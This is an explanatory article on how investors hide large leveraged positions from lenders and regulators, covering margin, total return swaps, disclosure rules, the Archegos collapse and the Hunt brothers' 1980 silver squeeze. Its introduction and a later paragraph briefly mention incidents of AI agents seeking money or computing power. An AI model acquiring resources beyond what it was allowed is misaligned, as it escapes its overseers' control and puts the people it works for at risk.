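# Hidden accumulation of financial positions, leverage and control before sudden collapse

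## How large positions are built, and who is supposed to see them

Sometimes an investor or a company builds a position, a debt or a stake far larger than its lenders, other traders or regulators realise, and the true size comes out only when nobody can unwind it without heavy loss. Well-known examples include the Hunt brothers' silver in 1980, the debts of the energy company Enron in 2001 and the share positions of the investment firm Archegos in 2021. Most such cases rest on borrowed money, collateral and contracts that stand in for ownership, which are ordinary arrangements and not improper in themselves. Much of the record often existed somewhere, so it matters a good deal who held which piece of it. The same question now arises about companies and trading accounts whose decisions are made by AI systems.

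### Leverage and margin

Leverage is the ratio of the positions an investor holds to the investor's own capital. An investor with $20 of capital who borrows $80 can buy $100 of shares, which is leverage of 5. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth only the $80 owed to the lender, and the investor's capital is gone. A 20% rise would have doubled it. In general, a fall of one divided by the leverage wipes out the capital, so it takes a 50% fall at leverage of 2 but only a 10% fall at leverage of 10. If the shares fall further, the lender loses money too.

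Lenders protect themselves by demanding collateral, which they call margin. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), an inquiry the bank commissioned into its own losses, gives an example. A client has $5,000 and a bank sets margin at 20%, so the client can buy $25,000 of a stock, $20,000 of it with the bank's money. The stock then drops to $22,000. The client's own stake is now $2,000, about 9% of the position, but the 20% margin requirement is now $4,400. The bank therefore makes a margin call for the missing $2,400, and if the client cannot pay, the bank may sell the stock.

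Initial margin is the collateral a client posts when a position opens. Variation margin is the further collateral the parties transfer as the position gains or loses value.

### Prime brokers and total return swaps

Hedge funds usually get their leverage from a prime broker, a bank that lends to investment funds and holds or finances their positions. In a traditional margin loan, the client owns the shares and the bank keeps them as security. The bank earns interest on the loan, as well as fees for lending shares to clients who want to sell short, or bet that a share price will fall. A large fund may use several prime brokers at once.

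A client can use a total return swap to get the same exposure without owning any shares. The bank agrees to pay the client any gain on a stock, and the client agrees to pay the bank interest and any loss. In Credit Suisse's example, the client posts $5,000 of initial margin against $25,000 of stock. The client makes $3,000 before interest if the stock rises to $28,000 and loses $3,000 plus interest if it falls to $22,000, the same result as with a margin loan.

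The bank does not want to bet against its own client, so when it enters the swap, its trader typically buys $25,000 of the stock straight away as a hedge. The bank's gains or losses on the shares then offset what it owes the client or receives from them as the price moves, leaving it with the interest and a commission. The law firm White & Case notes that a bank can instead hedge by finding another client who wants the opposite swap. But when the bank buys the shares, it owns them and appears as their owner, while the client who stands to gain or lose from them does not. The client usually cannot tell the bank how to vote the shares, and some banks have a policy of not voting them at all.

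The hedge works only while the client pays. If the client defaults after a fall, the bank is left holding shares worth less than it paid for them. Initial margin is meant to cover that gap, including any further fall before the bank can sell, but it can fall well short. The Archegos default cost the firm's banks around $10 billion, according to *Macaskill on Markets*, a column written for the default's fifth anniversary.

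A client's leverage depends on how the contract treats initial margin over time as well as on the opening percentage. Suppose the $25,000 position rises to $30,000. The bank owes the client $5,000 in variation margin. Under "dynamic" margining, the bank also recalculates the initial margin, keeps another $1,000 to hold it at 20%, and pays out only $4,000. Under "static" margining, the initial margin stays at $5,000, now 16.7% of the position, and the client can take out the whole gain. The leverage the bank offers has risen from 5 to 6 without a new loan agreement. Credit Suisse used static margin for its US clients' swaps. Some of those swaps ran for more than a year without resetting to the market price, which gave the margin a long time to shrink as a percentage of the position.

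### Futures

A futures contract is an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Here too the trader posts initial margin, and the exchange's clearing house revalues every position daily. According to *The Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*, a US government explainer, a trader whose account drops below a set maintenance level must pay in enough to bring it back to the initial amount. Traders can lose more than they first put in.

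An exchange and the brokers who clear trades there record every open futures contract, whereas a swap is a private contract between a bank and its client. Futures in many commodities also end in delivery of actual metal or grain. A trader who controls enough of both the supply and the contracts can corner the market, which means dictating the price to those who must deliver.

### Three ways a position stays out of sight

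The simplest way to hide a large position is to divide it among lenders. If a fund has swaps on 10% of a company's shares, spread evenly over five banks, each bank buys 2% as its hedge. Each may reasonably think it could sell 2% without much trouble, but none has planned for all five selling at once. Every bank's records are accurate, yet no bank has the numbers to work out the total. Using several lenders is common and legal, though a client who lies to them about the total may be breaking the law.

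A company can also move debts or assets out of its main accounts, usually into a special-purpose entity, a separate legal entity created for a narrow task. If accounting rules let the parent company leave the entity off its own balance sheet, a lender may study that balance sheet carefully and still misjudge what the company owes. Enron is the standard example. Adding up more reports of the same kind would not help much, because they would leave out the same entities.

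The records may also be false, as were the customer statements that Bernard Madoff's firm sent for years. An investor can then read everything available and still be misled. The remedy is to check the records with an independent party, such as the bank or depository that is supposed to hold the assets.

Real cases mix these. In some, concealment mattered less than it first appeared, because people failed to act on information they already had. Credit Suisse's inquiry concluded that the responsible staff had all the information they needed about Archegos and did not use it.

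### What the public, regulators and lenders receive

In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must publicly disclose it on Schedule 13D within five business days, giving their identity and intentions. Some investors who do not seek to influence control may file the shorter Schedule 13G instead. Ownership here means "beneficial ownership", which is roughly the power to vote or sell the shares or a right to acquire them within 60 days. People who agree to act together count as one holder.

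Schedule 13D mostly omits swaps. In guidance added in July 2026, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote that a standard swap settled only in cash gives the client no beneficial ownership, even of shares the bank holds as its hedge. A client who wants only the gains and losses therefore has nothing to report. The exception is a scheme to evade reporting, for instance where the client uses the swap to steer how the bank votes those shares or to arrange in advance to acquire them. As Ervine explains in *More on the Recent “Grab Bag of New CFIs”* (2026), the staff would ask whether the client knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the swap would falsely make its interest look purely economic.

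Form 13F is a quarterly list of holdings. Under the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), it applies to institutions that manage $100 million or more in US-listed shares and similar securities, and it is due 45 days after the quarter ends. It omits short positions, swaps and borrowing, and people who invest only their own money do not file. A stake bought in early January need not appear until mid-May, and one bought and sold within the quarter never appears. Banks do file, so the shares a bank holds to hedge a swap may well appear on a public list under the bank's name.

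Listed companies also publish annual accounts of their assets, debts and profits, with an outside auditor's opinion on whether they are fair. The accounts omit whatever the accounting rules allow the company to leave out, and they contain little about what happened between balance-sheet dates.

Regulators see large positions most fully in futures markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, receives each broker's total positions from the exchanges every day. These totals don't identify individual traders. In an example the CFTC invented, a broker's customers together hold 2,450 contracts to buy corn, which could belong to one trader or hundreds. A trader who had split a huge position among several brokers would not stand out either. Brokers must therefore also file large-trader reports, which give the daily position of every trader above a set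 size. Once a trader passes that size in any one expiry month, the broker reports the trader's whole futures and options position in the commodity.

Further forms identify who controls or has a financial interest in each large account, so that staff can add related accounts together (aggregation). Staff also check the brokers' reports against the exchange totals, and inquire if a broker with a big position reports few large traders. The reports are confidential, and the public gets only weekly totals. The reports cover futures and options but mostly exclude stocks of the physical commodity, which large hedgers in grains, soy and cotton report separately each month.

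Regulators get information on swaps from databases called repositories, to which dealers report individual contracts. To see the size of one client's position, someone has to add up the client's contracts across dealers. In 2021 the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1, which would have required anyone with a swap position above a threshold to disclose it publicly, along with any holdings of the underlying shares. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

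Form PF is a confidential report that advisers file on the private funds they run, such as hedge funds. Regulators use it to monitor leverage, exposures and possible stress, according to *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*, in the trade publication Finance Magnates. Advisers registered with the SEC generally file once they manage more than $150 million in private funds, and hedge fund advisers above $1.5 billion report in more detail, according to the law firm Proskauer's *SEC and CFTC Propose Rollback of Form PF Requirements*. A pending proposal would raise both thresholds. The form omits investors who are not registered advisers. That leaves out family offices like Archegos, firms that each manage one family's wealth, even if they trade exactly as a hedge fund would.

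**Lenders.** A prime broker knows everything about its own trades with a client but little about the client's trades elsewhere. Credit Suisse required hedge funds to supply, at a minimum, yearly audited accounts, a monthly net asset figure and their investment performance. Anything more was negotiated, and funds varied in how much they disclosed. A monthly net asset figure does not show how much the client has borrowed elsewhere, or whether it holds the same few stocks at every bank. Unlike readers of public filings, however, lenders can ask for more information or more margin, and turn down the business if they do not get it. It is less certain that they will do so when a competitor is offering easier terms.

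The evidence on how this works in practice is uneven. Official inquiries and trials can compel documents and testimony, but they mostly examine positions that ended in disaster. Press accounts come sooner but often rely on unnamed sources. Economic models show how hidden borrowing could grow and then unwind, but they don't establish that this happened in a given case. The track record of reporting rules and position limits, along with tests of warning methods on past data, can help show whether anyone could have known in time. For AI systems, the evidence so far is mainly from experiments, with some incidents in which AI agents sought money or computing power.

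## How Archegos spread its borrowing across banks

Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, a New York investor who had earlier run the hedge fund Tiger Asia. After Tiger Asia pleaded guilty in an insider-trading case in 2012, Hwang returned his clients' money, renamed the firm and carried on with about $500 million in assets. By March 2021 Archegos had positions of more than $160 billion, financed by about a dozen banks, and it collapsed within a week.

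The SEC's *Complaint* (2022), filed in a civil suit against Archegos, Hwang and three colleagues, is the fullest public account of the build-up. It presents only the SEC's side, but a jury later convicted Hwang of fraud and manipulation over the same events. Two of the colleagues, head trader William Tomita and chief risk officer Scott Becker, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify.

### From $10 billion to $160 billion

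The first three rows below are the SEC's figures. The last row is what Archegos told its brokers the night before it defaulted, according to Credit Suisse's inquiry. Gross positions are the sum of bets on rising and falling prices.

| Date | Capital | Gross positions | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | 6.4 |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | 7.0 |
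| 22 March 2021 | $36 billion | $160 billion | 4.4 |
| 25 March 2021, evening | $9–10 billion | $120 billion | 12–13 |

Archegos's leverage was lower at the peak than a year earlier. As the shares rose, the gains added to its capital, so its leverage fell even as its positions grew. A lender who watched only leverage would have thought the client was getting safer.

In March 2020 Archegos's ten largest holdings included Amazon and Microsoft, whose shares investors can sell in large amounts without much effect on the price. A year later Archegos had moved into the media companies ViacomCBS and Discovery and a group of Chinese companies, including Baidu, Tencent Music and the tutoring firm GSX Techedu. On 22 March 2021 the ten largest holdings totaled about $97 billion. ViacomCBS made up $28.6 billion of that, up from $6.7 billion at the start of January. Roughly $12 billion of the increase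 came from a rise in the price of shares Archegos already had exposure to, and the other $10 billion came from new buying.

Archegos's shares and swaps together covered more than 70% of GSX by late March, more than 60% of Discovery's Class A shares and more than half of ViacomCBS. These percentages are based on Archegos's own estimates of how many shares were available to trade.

### What the buying did to prices

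Hwang had once told his traders to buy slowly enough not to disturb the market. According to the SEC, he stopped doing this in the months before the collapse. He and Tomita knew that buying more than 10% to 15% of a day's trading in a stock tended to push its price up. When an analyst asked Hwang in June 2020 if a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, he replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying." Archegos's orders often made up more than 20% of a day's trading in a stock, and on one day in March 2021 they made up more than half of the trading in the online fashion company Farfetch.

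Archegos bought before the market opened, when few others were trading, and in the last half hour of the day, when a purchase has the most effect on the closing price. Banks used closing prices to work out what they owed on the swaps. Suppose a client has $10 billion of swaps and the shares close 5% higher. The bank now owes the client $500 million. At the 7.5% initial margin that Credit Suisse was charging, that is enough to open another $6.7 billion of swaps, which the bank hedges by buying $6.7 billion of shares, pushing prices up again.

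ViacomCBS's share price rose from about $40 in early January to $100 on 22 March, a rise that, according to the SEC, was out of line with the wider market and not justified by any public news. On 23 April it closed at $41.71. The rise and fall fits the charge of manipulation well, but it doesn't show how much of the rise Archegos caused, because banks had hurriedly sold Archegos's holdings between those two dates, which would have pushed the price down whatever had raised it.

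### Staying below 5%

Cash-settled swaps do not count towards the 5% disclosure threshold, so Archegos bought ordinary shares until it held nearly 5% of a company, then switched to swaps. Becker sent round a daily report comparing each shareholding with the threshold. The SEC called this a deliberate strategy to hide the total size of Archegos's positions, but it did not charge Archegos with breaking the 5% rule.

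The swaps left a public trace because the banks that bought shares as hedges appeared in filings as the owners, and staff at two banks noticed. In February 2021, one of them told Tomita that the main disclosed holders of GSX were banks, as one would expect if someone had large swaps with all of them. He worried that Archegos might have as much as 20% of the company. Tomita let him believe that the swaps belonged to other investors, although Archegos had exposure to about 59% of GSX. The bank accepted the answer and let Archegos add to its position.

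So a careful reader of public filings could work out the right question to ask, but only Archegos could answer it. A regulator with swap reports from every bank might have found the answer without asking Archegos, a possibility the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) later tested on Archegos data.

### How 20% margin became 6%

Until 2019 Archegos posted initial margin of 15% to 25% on its swaps at Credit Suisse. It then asked to post less, saying that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The cut had some justification at the time, because Archegos's swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held through the bank's margin-loan business. The bank also kept the right to raise margin when a position became too large relative to trading in the stock. Positions regularly passed that point, but the bank never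 used the right, which Credit Suisse's inquiry attributed to fear of alienating the client.

During 2020 the swaps became bets on rising prices, so the offset disappeared, but the low margin rate stayed. By September the average margin was 5.9%, enough for positions worth 17 times the margin, compared with 5 times at the old 20% rate.

The bank fixed the margin in dollars when a swap opened, so rising prices made an already thin margin even smaller relative to the position. A two-year swap on ViacomCBS opened at the start of January 2021, at about $36 a share, would have carried about $2.70 of initial margin per share. By 22 March, when the shares were at $100, that was 2.7% of the position.

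In February 2021 the bank's software engineers calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion, for a total of $4 billion, if its swaps moved to the dynamic rules that already applied to its margin loans. The inquiry found no sign that the head of the trading division's risk team, who had previously handled Archegos as a salesman, passed this number to the bank's separate credit risk department. He had an analyst draw up looser rules that required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it at the last minute. On 8 March a committee of senior executives decided that the bank should ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week.

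Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in accumulated gains. On 12 March it renewed $13 billion of swaps for another two years, mostly at a margin of 7.5%, and there is evidence that somebody did this by mistake. An extra $3 billion in margin would have covered more than half of the bank's eventual loss, if Archegos had paid it rather than taking its business elsewhere.

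### What Credit Suisse knew

Credit Suisse had two main measures of how much it could lose on Archegos. Potential exposure is an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. Scenario exposure is the estimated loss in a specified market shock. The bank also compared each position with the stock's average daily trading, because a position equal to several days' trading takes a long time to sell. The entries below come from the bank's inquiry.

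| Date | What the bank had on record |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than 10 times its $20 million limit |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million against a $250 million limit |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of nearly $530 million, the limit still $20 million |
| September 2020 | Four positions worth 2 to 4 days of trading in the stock |
| December 2020 | Two positions worth 5 to 10 days of trading |
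| January 2021 | Internal credit rating cut from BB- to B+; Archegos's estimate of the time to sell everything up from a few days to between two weeks and a month |
| March 2021 | Gross positions of $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next-largest swap client |

The December and January entries are hard to reconcile. A seller who keeps to 15% of each day's trading needs 33 trading days to sell a position worth 5 days of volume, and 67 days for one worth 10. A month has about 21 trading days. The bank could have seen from its own figures that Archegos's estimate was optimistic.

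Staff tolerated each warning. Risk managers discounted the breaches of the potential exposure limit because the bank had changed its calculation method in January 2020 and they distrusted the results for every client. When the scenario losses stayed high, the trading business argued for replacing the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a milder one called "Bad Week", and the risk department agreed. Archegos's losses under the milder scenario were still nearly twice the limit. In early 2021, the bank raised both limits as it lowered Archegos's rating. The new potential exposure limit was $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for funds with that rating.

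The credit analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor around September 2020 that everyone he trusted to stand up to the sales staff had left the trading division's risk team. In February 2021 the credit department suggested demanding another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million instead and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit there.

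Credit Suisse also had reason to think that Archegos held large positions at other brokers. In December 2020, Archegos told the bank's credit staff that its five largest positions came to 175% of its capital. The bank estimated that capital at $9.8 billion, which put the five positions at about $17 billion. In September, Archegos's entire holdings at Credit Suisse had been $9.5 billion. The analyst warned in February that Archegos had the same positions elsewhere, and that other banks might force a liquidation if they raised margins too. But his colleagues mostly saw the other brokers as competitors who would take the client if Credit Suisse asked for too much, and they never insisted on a fuller list of Archegos's holdings.

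Even the 175% was probably far too low. According to the SEC's figures, Archegos's five largest positions totalled $23.9 billion on 1 January, or 310% of the capital stated in the complaint and 244% of the higher capital figure that Credit Suisse had. The 175% may have been derived from the 35%, since it is exactly five times as large.

### What Archegos told the banks

Becker repeatedly told banks that Archegos's largest single position was 35% of its capital. The SEC alleged that chief financial officer Patrick Halligan had instructed him to use that number whether or not it was true. Archegos's ViacomCBS position was equal to 98% of its capital in November 2020 and more than 70% at the end of February 2021.

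The complaint covers false statements to eight banks, which it identifies by number. Becker falsely told one that Amazon was among Archegos's five largest holdings. He told several that Archegos could sell its whole portfolio within two weeks, although the largest positions would have taken months to sell at the pace he described. In November 2020 another bank asked Archegos to move its concentrated positions elsewhere and post more margin. Tomita blamed tax for the delay, when in fact no other bank had room for the positions.

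Archegos also gave a written assurance, in its contract with one bank, that its shares and swaps together came to less than 5% of any company. In December 2020 the parties raised the figure to 20%, and Hwang signed, although his exposure to several companies was far above that.

The SEC argues that the banks would not have lent Archegos so much had they known the truth. The complaint gives good evidence of this for some of them, which asked Archegos a direct question and extended credit based on the answer. The argument is weaker for Credit Suisse. The bank's inquiry concluded that Archegos had probably deceived it, but that staff had ample reason to cut the risk anyway. They could not check the 35% figure, but they could see for themselves that Archegos had been over the bank's own limits for almost a year.

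### The last week

After the market closed on Monday 22 March, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of its shares. The share price peaked that day according to the SEC, but was already down 6.7% according to Credit Suisse's inquiry.

On Tuesday the shares fell about 10%. Archegos tried to hold prices up by adding $2.6 billion of positions, mostly in the stocks it was already most exposed to. Its capital fell from $36.2 billion to $32.7 billion, and it faced margin calls of $2.5 billion for the next day.

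By Wednesday morning Archegos had almost no cash left. ViacomCBS priced its new shares at $85, and news of tighter US rules for foreign companies hurt Archegos's Chinese holdings; Tencent Music fell 20%. At about 2 pm Archegos asked one bank to return some spare margin. Becker told the bank's credit officer that Archegos had $9 billion in cash and was not in distress. The bank wired $248 million, which Archegos used to meet margin calls from its other banks. By evening Archegos had lost 48% of its capital that day. It expected margin calls of $10.7 billion in the morning and began telling its banks that it could not pay. The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer learned of the problem that night, and neither could recall having heard of Archegos before.

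Credit Suisse made margin calls for more than $2.8 billion on Thursday. Archegos replied that other banks' margin calls had used up its cash. After the market closed, it raised some money through a block trade, a single large sale at a discount, and the discount added to its losses. That evening it told its main brokers on a conference call that it had $120 billion of positions and less than a tenth of that in capital. It asked for a standstill, in which the banks would hold off declaring a default while Archegos sold gradually.

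The brokers declined. A slow sale might well have raised more for the banks as a group, but any one bank could do better by selling before the others, a race that economists have modelled. On Friday morning Credit Suisse declared a default and began to sell. The banks continued talks into the weekend but reached no agreement. Press reports at the time put Goldman Sachs's block sales that Friday at more than $10 billion.

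### Why some banks lost little

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion and Nomura nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*. Morgan Stanley disclosed losses of $911 million and UBS $861 million. Goldman Sachs described its losses as immaterial.

Speed seems to explain much of the difference in the banks' losses. Archegos had exposure to about half of the available shares in several companies, so the first bank to sell found buyers at close to Thursday's prices and the last did not. Margin probably also mattered. Archegos assured Credit Suisse that its margin rates were "pretty good" compared with other brokers' rates. If that was true, the other brokers held more margin against their positions when Archegos defaulted.

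A lawyer for investors in the companies whose shares fell told the federal appeals court in New York that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, unlike the other banks, had used inside information to sell billions of dollars of shares before the collapse. At the hearing, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025), the judges said that Archegos's quiet accumulation might trouble an ordinary investor. They also noted that the SEC permits the type of swaps Archegos used.

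The court ruled for the banks on 16 September 2025. Insider trading usually requires a breach of duty, and the judges found none. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) explains that Archegos was not an insider of the companies and owed their shareholders no duty, so the banks could not have taken part in breaching one. The banks also owed Archegos no duty of loyalty. They had negotiated at arm's length for the right to sell if it defaulted, and a client cannot create such a duty simply by confiding in its bank, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The investors had also accused the banks of tipping off favoured clients, but gave too little detail of what anyone had said. The court decided the case on the investors' written complaint, so no trial established when each bank started selling or what it knew.

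The Justice Department spent years investigating whether the banks had illegally coordinated their sales. It closed the investigation without charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank Collusion Probe in Archegos Meltdown Closes Without Charges* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

Credit Suisse did face penalties. In July 2023 UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse the month before, had to pay fines of $268.5 million to the Federal Reserve and £87 million to Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, reports that both regulators sharply criticized how Credit Suisse ran the division and its weak oversight of risk booked in London.

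### The trial

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Hwang and Halligan in April 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that prosecutors accused Hwang of lying to banks so he could expand his portfolio from $10 billion to $160 billion. Both men pleaded not guilty.

Hwang's defence was that he had bought shares he believed in, openly and with legal contracts. His lawyers sought documents from 11 banks to show that he had not used "lawfully executed swaps" to distort prices, according to the news site Inner City Press. The argument has some force, because manipulators normally plan to sell at the inflated price, while Hwang kept buying until he had more than he could sell and lost most of his fortune. Judge Alvin Hellerstein raised a similar doubt at a hearing in November 2023, remarking that manipulation for its own sake was meaningless. The prosecution could point out that higher prices released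 money for more buying, but that explains how the positions grew better than how Hwang expected to get out of them.

The law on market manipulation was also uncertain. Before the trial, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) argued that an earlier appeals court decision, *Mulheren*, cast doubt on whether a trader's intent alone can turn ordinary purchases into manipulation. In a 2017 case, a judge had told the jury that trading is manipulation only if the trader's sole intent is to create a false impression of the market. *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025) notes that such cases are extremely hard to prove when the trader has only traded and has made no false statements. But Hwang's firm had made many false statements, and the charges of defrauding the banks rested on them, so those charges would stand even if a court accepted the defence's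 view of the trading.

After a nine-week trial, the jury convicted both men in July 2024, Hwang on 10 of 11 counts. Edward Imperatore of Morrison Foerster (2024) called the law on manipulation "murky" but doubted that an appeal would succeed. In November 2024 Hellerstein sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison for schemes that defrauded at least nine banks, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*).

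Hwang was still free on bail in March 2026 while he appealed. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, according to Reuters' *Archegos' Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026). In the SEC's separate civil case, the agency told the court that March that settlement talks with him had been "very productive", according to Hoodline's *Wall Street's Fallen Whale Bill Hwang Inches Toward SEC Deal In Manhattan* (2026).

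## The Hunt brothers and silver, 1979–1980

Two exchanges recorded the futures contracts that made up about half of the Hunt family's silver position, whereas no exchange recorded Archegos's swaps. Even so, most of the Hunts' lenders had only a vague idea of the position's size. Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother William Herbert, sons of the Texas oilman H.L. Hunt, started buying silver in the early 1970s, partly as a hedge against inflation. By January 1980 they controlled about 195 million ounces, and ten weeks later they stopped paying their brokers.

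The fullest account is the SEC's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report that draws on the brokers' documents and testimony. The staff focused on the brokers and took no position on whether anyone broke the law.

### How the position grew

| Date | Silver price per ounce | Ounces controlled | Value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1979 | about $6 | 62 million | $375 million |
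| 31 July 1979 | about $9 | 123 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1 January 1980 | about $35 | 195 million | $6.8 billion |
| 17 January 1980 | $50 (peak) | about 195 million | $9.8 billion |

The first row comes from Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, notes on the economist Jeffrey Williams's book about the case. The other rows are the SEC's figures for Bunker, Herbert and a company they partly owned. The values in the last column are notional, because nobody could have sold that much silver near the quoted price. At the start of 1980, the holding equalled about 15% of estimated world stocks and 121% of what American industry had used in 1979.

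The Hunts set up International Metals Investment Co. (IMIC) in Bermuda in July 1979 with two Saudi partners, Ali Bin Mussalam and Mohammed Aboud Al-Amoudi. The Saudis held half the votes, and trusts for Bunker's and Herbert's children held the other half through another company. In August and September, IMIC bought futures on about 50 million ounces of silver through the broker Merrill Lynch.

A second group was buying at the same time through another broker, ContiCommodity. Senator Donald Stewart read out the names on ContiCommodity's silver accounts at a June 1980 hearing of the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry, published as *Price Volatility in the Silver Futures Market* (1980). They included Naji Nahas, a Lebanese businessman who later lived in Brazil; Banque Populaire, a Swiss bank; and Norton Waltuch, a ContiCommodity executive. By the end of August 1979, this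 "Conti group" and the Hunts together held 33,691 contracts of 5,000 ounces each.

Silver passed $11 on 4 September and reached $15.90 two weeks later. It was still about $16 in late November. Then it rose to $24 by 21 December and $34 by the end of the year, and on 17 January it briefly traded above $50.

### Where the money came from

Each day that silver rose, the Hunts' brokers wired them cash equal to the increase in the value of their futures contracts. At the start of 1980 Bunker, Herbert and IMIC held about 19,350 contracts, so every $1 rise in the price per ounce brought in $96.8 million. By then the two brothers had received about $1.4 billion this way, which they could spend on more silver or on anything else.

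The initial margin was small relative to the value of the silver. In August 1979 the minimum on an existing contract at New York's Commodity Exchange (Comex) was $5,000, when the silver in the contract was worth roughly $45,000. By the end of December the highest margin on either exchange was $30,000, for a contract worth more than $170,000.

The Hunts also borrowed against bullion. The brokerage firm Bache would lend 75% of the metal's market value, so a million ounces supported a loan of $7.5 million at $10 an ounce and more than $26 million at $35. The case brought by the CFTC, a US regulator, stressed this use of silver as collateral to buy more silver. But the SEC's figures suggest that borrowing was the smaller source of cash while prices were rising. Silver-related loans rose from $271 million in August 1979 to $522 million on 17 January. Most of the borrowing came afterwards, as prices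 fell. By 27 March the Hunts owed 16 lenders a total of $1.42 billion in silver-related loans and were borrowing mainly to keep what they had.

Bunker's daughter Mary and her husband, Albert Huddleston, used the gains on their silver contracts as margin for new ones, a practice known as pyramiding. When they opened a futures account at Bache in July 1979, they declared a net worth of $125,000, which they revised to $2 million later that month. Bache gave them a credit line of $100,000 in August and had raised it to $15 million by early February 1980, largely because silver had made them rich on paper. In mid-January they had also agreed to buy 750,000 ounces in London at an average of $46.35 an ounce, a purchase that eventually lost $22.8 million.

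### Who knew how much

Walter Goldschmidt, ContiCommodity's chairman, told the Senate hearing that the exchanges' clearinghouses knew in September how large the biggest positions were, but that individual brokers did not. The CFTC had its own reports from large traders, and it later put the futures holdings of Bunker, Herbert and their brother Lamar at 15,910 contracts on 26 December. So the clearinghouses and the CFTC could see a very large position months before the crash.

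They had much less information about the rest. Comex set up a special committee on silver on 3 October 1979 and interviewed Herbert Hunt on 6 November. According to Portland State University, he told the committee that he was not working with the Conti group, had no physical silver and did not intend to take delivery. His claim to have no physical silver is very hard to reconcile with his audited accounts, which valued his bullion at $290 million on 24 September. The Hunts supplied those accounts to a bank, but an exchange had no routine way to see them. In December Bunker took delivery on 400 contracts at one broker alone.

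The Hunts also held metal and forward contracts in London and Zurich, which did not appear in the American exchanges' records. They traded through about 20 futures brokers, and the SEC counted 21 family members and related entities that owned or traded silver that winter. Hunt Energy, a family company in Dallas, kept the books for most of them, recording every position, margin call and loan. As far as the record shows, nobody outside the family had a comparable set of accounts.

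Brokers could have asked the Hunts how much silver they held in total, but members of Bache's credit committees testified that they never considered doing so. One of them explained that "[i]t's not the type of thing you do with a customer." They didn't ask other brokers either, because brokers treated such information as confidential. Bache's chairman, Harry Jacobs, took some comfort from a tour of the family's oil companies, but didn't know whether the brothers could use those companies' money to pay Bache. Family trusts owned the shares, and the brothers had no right to the trusts' capital.

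Another broker, E.F. Hutton, agreed to lend Bunker up to $100 million based on a form in which he listed both his total assets and his net worth as $400 million. He left the liabilities side blank. Under accounts at other brokers, he wrote only "Bache".

Charles Mattey, Bache's broker for the Hunts, was unusually well placed to connect some of this information. He sat on both Comex's board of governors and the Bache committee that set customers' credit limits, and he earned about 70% of his 1979 pay from the Hunt accounts. Mattey testified that he took no part in discussing his own clients' limits. He also didn't tell his colleagues about Comex's worries, because he believed he had a duty to keep the board's business private. But the *Wall Street Journal* published at least 40 articles about silver between August and March, so Bache could have learned from the press that the market was in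 an unusual state.

The banks also had incomplete information. In February 1980 Bache lent the Hunts another $193 million, which brought its loans to them to $233 million. It had borrowed that money from ten banks without naming the customer or telling each bank that its loan was part of a larger package. First National Bank of Chicago lent Bache $75 million, on top of the $223 million it had already lent directly to Hunt interests. The bank said it had not known that customers' silver was backing the loan, but the SEC staff thought the evidence suggested that it had known this and that the customers were the Hunts.

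### The danger to Bache

At the end of 1979 Bache was carrying $1.45 billion of silver for the Hunts, with only $317 million of their money behind it, because they had withdrawn nearly all their gains. A fall of $7.47 an ounce would have used up that money. A further fall of $3.40 would have created losses equal to the book value of Bache's parent company. In January 1980 the price of silver moved by an average of 9% a day, or more than $3 at a price of $35.

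Bache nonetheless appeared to meet its capital requirements throughout the crisis because of how brokers valued futures. The exchanges limited how far the price of most silver contracts could move in a day (to $1 an ounce by January), but set no limit for the contract in its delivery month. When silver fell fast, that contract's price (the "spot" price) dropped at once and the others followed at $1 a day. Nobody would buy the later contracts at their official prices, so anyone who wanted to sell one had to accept something close to the spot price.

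On 14 March the spot price was $21, and the later contracts averaged $10.72 more. Brokers used the later contracts' higher prices to decide when to make margin calls and whether an account was in deficit. At those prices, the Hunts' accounts at Bache's brokerage arm were worth $130 million more than they owed. At the spot price they were $107 million short, and the firm had only $38 million of capital above the legal minimum. If Bache had liquidated the Hunts' positions that day and recovered nothing more from them, its capital would have fallen about $69 million below the minimum.

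The exchanges, the SEC and the CFTC knew about this method of valuation and had accepted it. In 1979, shortly before the silver boom, the SEC had also removed most of its extra capital charges for brokers with concentrated commodity positions. The staff recommended restoring these charges and limiting each broker's exposure to any one customer. They thought this limit would make stricter rules on customers' financial information unnecessary.

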